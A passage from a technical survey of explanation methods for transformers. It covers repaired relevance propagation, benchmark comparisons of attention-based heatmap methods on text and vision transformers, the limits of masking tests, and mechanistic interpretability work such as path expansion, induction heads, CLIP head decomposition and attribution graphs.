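The repaired rules treat the attention weights and the factor 1/√(ε + Var) as constants during the backward pass. An attention head then becomes a weighted sum and LayerNorm becomes a linear map, so Gradient × Input conserves relevance in both. In the head above, the two tokens receive 4 × 0.75 = 3 and 0 × 0.25 = 0. In the LayerNorm example, the gradients are now 1.5 and −1.5, so the inputs 3 and 1 receive 4.5 and −1.5, which sum to 3.

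Programmers can implement this by adding a "detach" command in two places to stop the gradient at chosen quantities. The backward pass also needs slightly less computation. On film reviews from SST-2, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for ordinary Gradient × Input and 0.016 for GAE.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the network's output. With the repair, the two nearly matched, and the remaining differences probably came from bias terms, which are constants that belong to no input. With ordinary Gradient × Input on a digit-recognition network, the sums tended to fall as the output rose. GAE, rollout and attention flow did not conserve the output either.

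Because the repaired rule treats attention weights as fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. In the question "What colour is the cat?", the word "cat" may matter mainly because it directs attention to the right region, but the rule gives it no relevance for doing so. Later work on circuit tracing had the same limitation because it also froze attention patterns.

### Results on text, molecules and digits

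The main test adds tokens to an empty input, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the probability of the correct class. A larger area under the probability curve is better. Ali and colleagues used seven text datasets, a set of molecules, and MNIST handwritten digits divided into superpixels (small groups of neighbouring pixels).

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Molecules | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
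| Random | .664 | .673 | .624 | .324 |
| Last-layer attention | .712 | .708 | .620 | .862 |
| Rollout | .713 | .738 | .653 | .358 |
| GAE | .821 | .872 | .675 | .426 |
| Gradient × Input | .847 | .920 | .646 | .942 |
| Repair in attention only | .855 | .911 | .645 | .942 |
| Repair in LayerNorm only | .907 | .935 | .702 | .947 |
| Both repairs | .908 | .939 | .707 | .948 |

The version with both repairs did best on all nine datasets. Most of the gain came from the LayerNorm repair, as expected from the derivation, since the loss at LayerNorm is almost total.

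The digit results complicate the case for conservation. Ordinary Gradient × Input reached .942, only .006 less than the repaired version, even though the sum of its scores moved in the opposite direction to the output. Perturbation tests use only the order of the scores, which can be good even when the total is wrong. Conservation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking, but it is needed to say that a patch accounts for 20 percent of a class score.

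Last-layer attention also did far better on the digits than rollout and GAE, which assigned much of their relevance to empty background. A second test removed the least relevant parts first and measured how much the output changed. Rollout had an error of 115.2, compared with 69.8 for removing parts in a random order. The digit network had only two layers, so its tokens had little chance to mix and rollout had little to correct.

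### Why the two papers rank GAE differently

GAE ranked first among the transformer methods that Liu and colleagues tested on all five measures they reported. In the other paper, it did worse than the repaired LRP on all nine datasets and worse than ordinary Gradient × Input on six of them. The results differ partly because Liu and colleagues did not test a repaired LRP.

The models also differ. On LXMERT and VisualBERT, which are deep networks, Gradient × Input lost all information about the sign. The method still worked on the text transformers and two-layer graph network that Ali and colleagues used.

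The activation test may also favour signed scores. It adds tokens in order of relevance, so tokens that count against the class should come last. Repaired LRP can give these tokens negative scores, while GAE's clipping tends to score them about the same as tokens that have no effect.

The papers do agree on the older methods. GAE beat rollout on every measure in the first paper and on all nine datasets in the second. But neither paper tested a standard vision transformer that classifies photographs, so the most important comparison for ViT heatmaps was still missing in 2022.

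### Relevance through the softmax and the feed-forward blocks

Achtibat and colleagues returned to the attention weights in 2024 with AttnLRP. Instead of freezing the weights, it passes relevance through the softmax to the match scores and from there to queries and keys. If the attention weights p have relevances R, the general LRP rule gives each match score q

relevance of qᵢ = qᵢ × (Rᵢ − pᵢ × ΣR)

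A match score gets relevance of its own sign if its weight's share of the relevance is larger than the weight. Suppose again that the scores are 1.1 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and all the relevance, 1, belongs to the first weight. The first score then receives 1.1 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.275. In the question about the cat, the word "cat" can now receive relevance for steering the attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of the method, which is again Gradient × Input with changed backward rules for attention, normalisation and non-linear functions.

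*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the 2022 implementation also had no LRP rule for the activation function in the feed-forward blocks and used the ordinary gradient instead. With GELU, this can reverse the sign of the relevance. For example, an input of −1 gives an output of −0.159 with a slope of −0.083, so an output relevance of 1 becomes −0.52 at the input. The usual LRP rule for such functions passes the relevance on unchanged.

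Residual connections also remained a difficulty. Chefer, Gur and Wolf had normalised the two branches in 2020, although only their totals, so Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) go too far in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* when they claim that LRP for transformers had ignored these connections. Otsuki and colleagues divide the relevance entry by entry, in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two numbers added. This has the old drawback of treating a negative contribution as support. Their raw maps for ResNet, a convolutional network, also concentrated too much on irrelevant regions, so they rounded the scores to eight levels to even them out.

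*LibraGrad* (2024) corrects the gradient itself by balancing its flow through the network, and existing methods can then use the corrected gradient in place of the ordinary one. One test used MLP-Mixer-L, an image classifier that splits a picture into patches like a vision transformer but has no attention. On four perturbation scores, where a random order gets about 50, the correction raised Gradient × Input from 57–62 to 69–79. The repaired LRP of 2022 scored 61–68.

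Since this network has no attention heads, the gain must come from other parts. The 2022 method already repairs LayerNorm, so the activation functions may explain some of the difference. The corrected gradient helped other methods much less. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, gained at most 0.8 points. The size of the improvement depends on the method that uses the gradient, although *LibraGrad* claims universally better attributions in its title.

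### Which methods lead on vision transformers

In July 2026, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues finally compared most of these methods on the same vision transformers in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and included their own method, GradSkip.

GradSkip weights each head by the gradients at the tokens it attends to and by how concentrated its attention is. At each block, it splits relevance between the attention path and the residual connection according to the size of gradient times activation after and before the block, whereas rollout always splits it equally.

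The table shows results for ViT-Base. The first three columns give the insertion score minus the deletion score, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour, black or random values. "Violations" is the test by Liu and colleagues with the mean colour. "Pointing" is the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box around the object.

| Method | Mean | Black | Random | Violations | Pointing |
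|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.868 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.861 |
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.823 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.805 |
| Pe-LRP | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.614 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.753 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.768 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.484 |
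| ViT-CX | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.700 |
| Transition Attention Maps | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.737 |
| LRP with both repairs | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.582 |

MUTEX and TIS, the strongest competitors, mask parts of the input and observe the effect. MUTEX derives its masks from the attention matrices, and TIS removes tokens after the network adds their position vectors. Finer-CAM is a version of Grad-CAM that explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. Pe-LRP, from *Revisiting LRP* (2025), also accounts for the relevance of position vectors.

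The methods repaired on theoretical grounds did less well on photographs. LRP with both repairs ranked first on every dataset in 2022 but last or close to last here, and AttnLRP scored about the same as Transformer attribution from 2020. Their pointing scores may be low partly because their maps are noisy, since a single stray pixel can decide the result. The choice of rules for the linear layers could also matter. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and an independent test could give different results.

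GradSkip's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. Buratti and colleagues chose its two settings on ImageNet validation images with ViT-Base and the same measures. With the balance between gradient and concentration at 0.75 instead of 0.5, its score with the mean colour falls from 0.45 to 0.42, below MUTEX's score. With the other setting at 0.5 instead of 0.25, it falls to 0.38. They also tuned the competing methods, but report no margins of error for the main table.

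GradSkip also has the fewest violations, even though it uses absolute values throughout and so cannot produce a negative score. Evidently, the patch it picks supports the answer more often than the patches other methods pick. As in the 2022 ablation, a low violation ratio does not show that a method detects evidence against a class.

GradSkip and the three LRP methods need between 67 and 69 billion operations per image, MUTEX about 1,000 billion, TIS about 17,800 billion and RISE about 141,000 billion. The masking methods are therefore practical for explaining a few critical images, but probably not for screening a whole dataset.

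### Rankings change with the test

ViT-CX, another masking method, ranks ninth in the table when the mean colour fills the gaps and fourth when random values do. AttnLRP ranks above the repaired LRP with the mean colour but below it with black. Finer-CAM scored 0.37 against Pe-LRP's 0.32 on photographs, but 0.23 against 0.30 on microscope images of blood cells.

The largest change came with a different task, when Buratti and colleagues compared heatmaps for SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel, with object outlines. TIS, third in the table for ViT-Base, had the lowest mean intersection over union of all the methods, at 0.083. Transition Attention Maps moved up to third with 0.228. This overlap score measures plausibility, so it need not agree with the faithfulness tests, but a reader who saw only one of the two tables would choose a different method depending on which one it was.

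*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found a similar dependence in May 2026 with maps of defects on silicon wafers. With removed pixels set to zero, rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.211 (lower is better), while Grad-CAM on three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. RISE scored about 0.1 on all four networks, although it was only average on ViT-Base in the table above. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed. They conclude that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, explanation method and way of masking, not on the explanation method alone.

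That experiment cannot show whether rollout or Grad-CAM is better, because each was used to explain a different network. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on heatmap methods and also chose not to give a single ranking, because the papers measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness with different procedures.

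Across these comparisons, methods that use gradients or masking usually beat raw attention and rollout. Masking methods and GradSkip give the best results on ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. The ranking of the methods in between depends on the test.

### The objection to masked images

Almost all this evidence comes from masked inputs, and a network may react to them simply because they look unfamiliar. Masking the same share of the input for every method does not remove the problem. If one map's high scores are scattered, masking those areas may turn the photograph into a chequered pattern, while masking with another map may remove a compact region and leave the rest intact. These patterns may confuse the network to different degrees, regardless of what they hide.

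One response is to use several replacement schemes. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three: removing the token, which shortens the sequence; setting the attention to it to zero; and replacing it with a mask token or, for an image region, a vector of zeros. They still list masking as a limitation of their test. Averaging also hides any disagreement between the schemes. The comparison by Buratti and colleagues gives separate figures for each scheme it uses, so readers can see which rankings depend on the choice of replacement.

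The best way to fill in pixels depends on the data. On the wafer maps, zero is the background value, so setting a pixel to zero produces a value that is common in the network's training data. Each pixel is either background, a working chip or a defective one, and blurring creates intermediate values that do not occur in the original maps. The result with zeros therefore probably deserves more weight in that study. Photographs have no such natural value.

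In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough reply, which was to remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images and retrain the network. The masked images are then familiar to the network, so a fall in accuracy must come from lost information. But the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explained. If the original network recognised dogs by their ears and the new one learns to use their legs, accuracy may stay high even though the heatmap correctly highlighted the ears. Retraining also requires heatmaps for the whole training set and a new network for each method and each share of pixels removed.

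Retraining can also fail in the other direction, because the new network can learn to identify the class from the shape of the mask. If a method removes exactly the outline of a bird, for example, the network can recognise the bird by the shape of the hole. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", keeps the original network and fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels so that the mask is harder to detect. The resulting images are less strange, but the filled pixels are still made up, and the score still partly depends on how the network responds to them.

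## From heatmaps to circuits, December 2021 to 2026

A heatmap scores the input tokens but does not show which parts of the network used them. If a map for "freight car" highlights the painted side of a wagon, the network may have recognised the container, the lettering or the graffiti. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each internal component computes and how the components' outputs combine into an answer. The components may be attention heads, neurons or learned features. A group that performs a task together is called a circuit.

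Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with language models that had at most two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Their algebra also lets us state exactly what rollout leaves out.

### A transformer as a sum of paths

An attention head does two separate things. Its attention weights determine which tokens it moves information between, and its value and output matrices determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues multiply these two matrices into one, W_OV, and write the head's output as

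h(X) = (A ⊗ W_OV) X

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product. Here it means that A mixes the tokens while W_OV changes each token's vector separately. If X has one token per row, the result is A X W_OVᵀ.

The weights in A normally change with the input. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and reusing them in the second. With these frozen weights, an attention-only network is a linear function of its input:

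output = (I + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ W_OV,ₕ)_L … (I + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ W_OV,ₕ)_1 X

Each bracket is one layer, and I is the residual connection. The formula omits biases and LayerNorm.

Multiplying out the brackets turns the product into a sum over paths, which Elhage and colleagues call path expansion. Two layers give

I + Σ A₁ ⊗ W₁ + Σ A₂ ⊗ W₂ + Σ A₂A₁ ⊗ W₂W₁

where the subscripts now stand for the layer and W is short for W_OV. The first term is the direct path through the residual connections. The next two contain the heads of each layer acting alone. The last contains pairs of heads, where an upper head moves what a lower head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, since it has its own attention pattern, A₂A₁, and its own matrix, W₂W₁.

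With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. With twelve layers, as in ViT-Base, it would have 13¹² terms, or about 23 trillion, even without counting the feed-forward blocks.

In a classifier, multiplying the final CLS vector by the weights for one class gives each path a positive or negative contribution, and these contributions add up to the class score. Gradient × Input gives each token's total without listing the paths, because it is exact for a linear function. The 2022 repair that detaches the attention weights and the normalisation factor therefore does the same calculation on an attention-only model.

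Elhage and colleagues fold most of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights, but the division by the standard deviation remains and rescales the paths by an amount that depends on the input. They warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

### Rollout assumes that heads only copy

Suppose every W_OV were the identity matrix divided by H, the number of heads. Each layer would then become

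I + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ (I/H) = (I + M) ⊗ I

where M is the attention matrix averaged over the heads. The product over all layers is

(I + M_L) … (I + M_1) ⊗ I = 2ᴸ R ⊗ I

R differs from the rollout matrix only in scale, because rollout halves each factor. For 12 layers, R is 4,096 times the rollout matrix, but this scaling has no effect on the heatmap.

Rollout is thus exact for a transformer whose heads all copy complete vectors. No head in ViT-Base can do this, because its value vectors have only 64 numbers, so W_OV can carry at most 64 of the 768 dimensions of a token's vector. W_OV can also reverse the sign of what it carries or shrink it almost to zero. Rollout leaves out all of these effects, as well as the content of the tokens and the classifier's weights.

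Rollout also gives every pair of heads in two layers the same weight, although many pairs may not interact. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads work in small subspaces and can easily avoid one another. Suppose that vectors have two entries, that the lower head reads the first entry and writes to the second, and that the upper head reads only the first. Then

W₁ = [0 0; 1 0], W₂ = [0 0; 1 0], W₂W₁ = 0

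In the small network used earlier to explain rollout, 0.2 of p2's score of 0.3 came from a path through p1. With these two matrices, that path would carry nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested how much such paths matter in a two-layer language model. They froze the attention patterns, ran the model several times, each time allowing paths through one more head, and compared the losses. The virtual heads had a small effect. Rollout's main improvement on a simple sum over layers is that it includes such paths, so it would have gained little over the sum in this model. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, but the experiment does not show how much they matter in ViT-Base.

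### A circuit that a heatmap would misread

The weights of even a one-layer model allow predictions that a heatmap does not. A head's attention weights depend on the current word and an earlier one, while its effect on the prediction of the next word depends only on the earlier one. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

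In two-layer models they found induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Anna Weber" and later "Anna" again. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so the vector at "Weber" includes the information that "Anna" came before it. At the second "Anna", an induction head in the next layer uses this information to attend to "Weber" and makes it more likely as the next word.

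Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that would come next.

The induction head's own attention map usefully highlights "Weber". But the first "Anna" also matters, because it determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because it works through the key. Freezing attention removes this influence. Rollout gives the first "Anna" a score, but as if its content had travelled through "Weber" to the output.

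Gradients can also miss a token's influence on where a head attends. When one of two tokens has an attention weight of p, the weight changes with its match score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Elhage and colleagues note that when a head attends almost entirely to one token, gradients may therefore give little attribution to the token that caused it to do so. GAE is open to the same problem because the gradient for the lower layer's attention passes through the upper layer's softmax.

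### Splitting CLIP's image representation

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image vector with the vectors of captions such as "An image of a dog". *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this shared space to describe in words what each attention head contributes to the image vector.

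They wrote the image vector as the sum of the initial CLS token, the output of every feed-forward block at the CLS position, and one vector for every combination of layer, head and patch:

c = P α W_OV z

Here z is the patch's vector when it enters the layer, α is the CLS token's attention weight on that patch, and P maps the result into the space shared with text. Summing the vectors over patches gives a head's contribution, and summing them over layers and heads gives a patch's contribution. The dot products of the patch contributions with a caption's vector form a signed heatmap for that caption.

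Gandelsman and colleagues tested which layers contribute directly by replacing the layers' contributions with averages over the ImageNet validation set. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| Model | Original | Feed-forward contributions averaged | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 1.65 |

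Replacing all attention layers except the last four also had little effect. The other components may still matter, because the experiment changed only what they add directly to the final vector, and later layers still received their original outputs.

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. Given a head's outputs for many images and a pool of captions, it picks the caption whose direction accounts for the most variation in those outputs. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining captions, and repeats.

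The procedure avoids choosing near-synonyms. For example, suppose a head's outputs are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the captions "red", "dark red" and "round" have the directions (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). The procedure picks "red" first because it has the largest variance, 9. Removing the "red" direction leaves "dark red" with a variance of only 0.01, so the procedure picks "round" second, with a variance of 1.

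TextSpan gave several heads in ViT-L consistent labels. The top captions for one head described a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, while those for another described numbers of people and written numerals. Other heads had captions about colours, textures or places. TextSpan picks labels from a pool of captions that ChatGPT generated, so it cannot find a role that no caption describes.

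An intervention by Gandelsman and colleagues gives stronger evidence than the labels. They removed heads associated with the background in Waterbirds, a dataset where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 48 to 73 percent.

The patch maps account for the value vectors, the individual heads, the sign and the class, which raw attention leaves out, but they do not trace how tokens mix. By the time a patch reaches the last four layers of ViT-L, it has exchanged information with other patches in 20 layers, yet the map shows its contribution at its original position. Gandelsman and colleagues report that the maps segment objects better than earlier zero-shot methods based on CLIP. This result is a test of plausibility, and it suggests that much local information survives the mixing.

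The method does not transfer directly to every architecture. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the simple formula fails for transformers that restrict attention to windows or grids. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies the idea to a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network, which uses attention only to pool the final features. This version has few attention heads relative to the number of concepts it has learned, so each head represents several. The paper therefore splits the contributions further, into those of individual neuron-head pairs.

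### Relevance propagation in the search for circuits

Researchers usually look for circuits by activation patching. They run a language model on two similar sentences, replace one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measure how much the answer changes. A popular example is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Patching between versions with different names shows which components identify the right person.

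Patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the answer. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but it can fail for the same reasons as Gradient × Input.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaced the gradients in this calculation with coefficients from LRP. The earlier GELU example shows how this can help. Changing the input from −1 to 0 raises the output by 0.159, but the gradient at −1 predicts a fall of 0.083. The LRP coefficient is the output divided by the input, which is 0.159 at −1 and predicts a rise of 0.159. This prediction is exact only because the new input is zero.

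On the task with the two names, attribution patching's estimates for the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of actual patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. This comparison tests faithfulness because it checks the estimates against measured changes inside the model. But the figures come from one task and one type of component, where ordinary gradients failed almost completely. Rezaei Jafari found the clearest gains in feed-forward outputs and in the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that the residual connections carry from layer to layer. The gains may be smaller for attention heads.

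The result seems to conflict with GAE, which dropped LRP from Transformer attribution without performing worse. But Transformer attribution multiplied LRP relevance by an ordinary gradient, so any errors in the gradient remained, whereas RelP replaces the gradient. The tests also differ, because a heatmap only has to rank tokens well, while RelP has to estimate the size of each component's effect.

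RelP also matched the faithfulness of integrated gradients, using less computation, in finding circuits made of learned features. These features have become a common alternative to neurons and heads.

### Attribution graphs

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the colour green. A replacement model uses features in place of the original neurons, so a circuit consists of parts people can name.

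Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement model to build attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes their replacement model as based on a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the feed-forward blocks using features that can contribute to several later layers. The graph's nodes are features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to identify circuits for arithmetic and multi-step reasoning.

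If the attention patterns and normalisation factors are held constant, everything between two features is linear, which makes the edges easier to compute. Path expansion then applies with features at both ends instead of an input token and an output. For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and reaches a second token through an attention weight of 0.5. If the matrices between the two features pass on 0.4 of it in the next feature's input direction, the contribution is 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

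The feed-forward blocks were the main gap in the 2021 framework, because Elhage and colleagues could not treat them as linear. Attribution graphs include the blocks' computations as features, but they do this by using a replacement for the blocks. The explanation is therefore partly about the replacement, which may work differently from the original.

### Features in a vision transformer

A photograph has hundreds of tokens, so a graph with a node for every feature at every patch would be too large to read. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shrinks the graph by averaging each feature over all tokens and connecting features only between neighbouring layers of the residual stream. The resulting graph does not show attention between patches.

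The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three networks, a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, and described about 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found features easier to interpret than neurons. To find a circuit, the method starts with the most important features in the last layer and works backwards, choosing the features with the strongest edges to those already selected. It estimates the strength of an edge by multiplying gradients by the difference between a feature's activation and its median activation.

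*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures faithfulness by how much of the class score the circuit reproduces on its own. If the score is 10 with all features, 2 with none and 8 with the circuit, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 75 percent. The table also shows the share lost when the circuit is removed, and "causality", which is how much the activation of later features in the circuit falls on average when the researchers switch off earlier ones. The figures are percentages, measured on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged over circuit sizes.

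| Circuit | Faithfulness, ViT | Faithfulness, CLIP | Loss without circuit, ViT | Causality, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Basic method | 64.9 | 50.7 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
| With selection by edges | 74.2 | 52.2 | 93.4 | 48.6 |
| With corrected gradients as well | 94.1 | 82.3 | 99.6 | 54.5 |

The full method reproduces the output well, but the evidence for the individual connections is weaker. The causality score is 54.5 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for random features. Removing a circuit is a poor test here, because removing random features already lowers the score by 78 percent.

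One circuit for a Granny Smith apple begins with features for green in the early layers. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and a feature for Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9. In another circuit, the feature for "freight car" depends on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is a spurious clue, since it often appears on freight cars but does not define them.

The researchers switched off such features in seven classes with known spurious clues, then measured how well the network separated images of the real object from images with only the clue. The score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. Each edit used a circuit from a single image and required no retraining. A method that analysed the whole training set of each class reached 0.917.

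A heatmap might also have highlighted the graffiti, but it would not have provided a feature to switch off. However, these circuits cannot show which part of the photograph activated a feature, because averaging over tokens removes the location.

### Descent and resemblance

Path expansion resembles rollout, but this does not show that one came from the other. Elhage and colleagues say that most of their mathematics is not new and credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same path structure. They do not discuss rollout or the methods of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. They do discuss the earlier criticism of attention as an explanation, and they credit Kobayashi and colleagues with scaling attention weights by the length of the value vectors.

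The forum post *transformer circuits*, which announced the first results, quotes a summary that names the Distill Circuits Thread as the project's inspiration. That series of articles reverse-engineered a convolutional network for images, so the approach began with image models, moved to language models and later returned to images.

The later papers differ in what they take from research on heatmaps:

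| Work | Acknowledged basis | Relation to the methods of 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP decomposition | Elhage and colleagues | Cites Chefer and colleagues as an example of heatmap research |
| RelP | Attribution patching and LRP | Shares LRP with Transformer attribution |
| Residual replacement model | Feature circuits in language models, and *LibraGrad* | Cites rollout and GAE as background |

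Gandelsman and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier methods, including those of Chefer and colleagues, Grad-CAM, and Voita and colleagues, which they write explain a model's output without interpreting the computation in between. The citation doesn't show that they built on Chefer and colleagues' work.

LRP does connect RelP to Transformer attribution, but it dates from 2015, so the two methods may simply have drawn on it separately. The residual replacement model is the clearest case of a circuit method using heatmap research. Its corrected gradients extend *LibraGrad*, which was designed for heatmaps of vision transformers, and they raised faithfulness on CLIP from 52.2 to 82.3 percent. The paper lists rollout, GAE and the repaired LRP of 2022 among existing attribution methods, but it uses none of them and does not cite the December 2020 method.

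The frozen attention patterns in attribution graphs probably come from the circuits project's own 2021 framework rather than from the 2022 repair of LRP, because Tom Henighan, Tom Conerly and Chris Olah co-wrote both that framework and *Circuit Tracing*. The LRP repair uses much the same calculation.

### What interventions add

Circuit research changes a head, a neuron or a feature inside the network and leaves the photograph intact, whereas perturbation tests change the input. Changing the network's parts can show whether it uses the container or the graffiti painted on it, which a heatmap cannot. Voita and colleagues had already removed heads in 2019, before the 2021 framework. Path expansion and learned features give researchers smaller and more meaningful parts to remove.

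The objection to masked images applies here too. Replacing a head's output or a feature's activation with its average or median can create a combination that never occurs in the network, which may itself change the answer. Redundancy is also a problem, because when one head is removed, another may supply the same information, just as the second dog in a photograph can replace the first.

### Why attention patterns form

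Freezing attention leaves open why a head attends to one token instead of another. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call the QK circuit after the queries and keys. The match score between tokens i and j is

score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. Because each vector is a sum of earlier contributions, the score is also a sum, with one term for every pair of contributions. In the second layer of a model with 12 heads per layer, each token's vector has 13 parts, one from the original token and one from each head below. Every score therefore has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. An induction head depends mainly on the terms in which the key contains the output of the previous-token head.

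The terms explain a score more easily than they explain an attention weight, because the softmax computes each weight from all the scores. A patch can gain attention without any change in its own score if another patch's score falls.

AttnLRP, still in use in 2026, can credit a word for directing attention, but it again produces a score for each token and does not identify the heads that produced the match. The residual replacement model of 2025 lets gradients pass through the attention layers, so it captures their influence only indirectly, and the paper acknowledges that the model does not explain what these layers do.

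For images, the number of tokens makes the problem harder. One head in ViT-Base has 197 × 197 = 38,809 match scores, each with many terms. Only 197 of these scores belong to the CLS token. The paper on the residual replacement model suggests studying how this token interacts with the others as future work.
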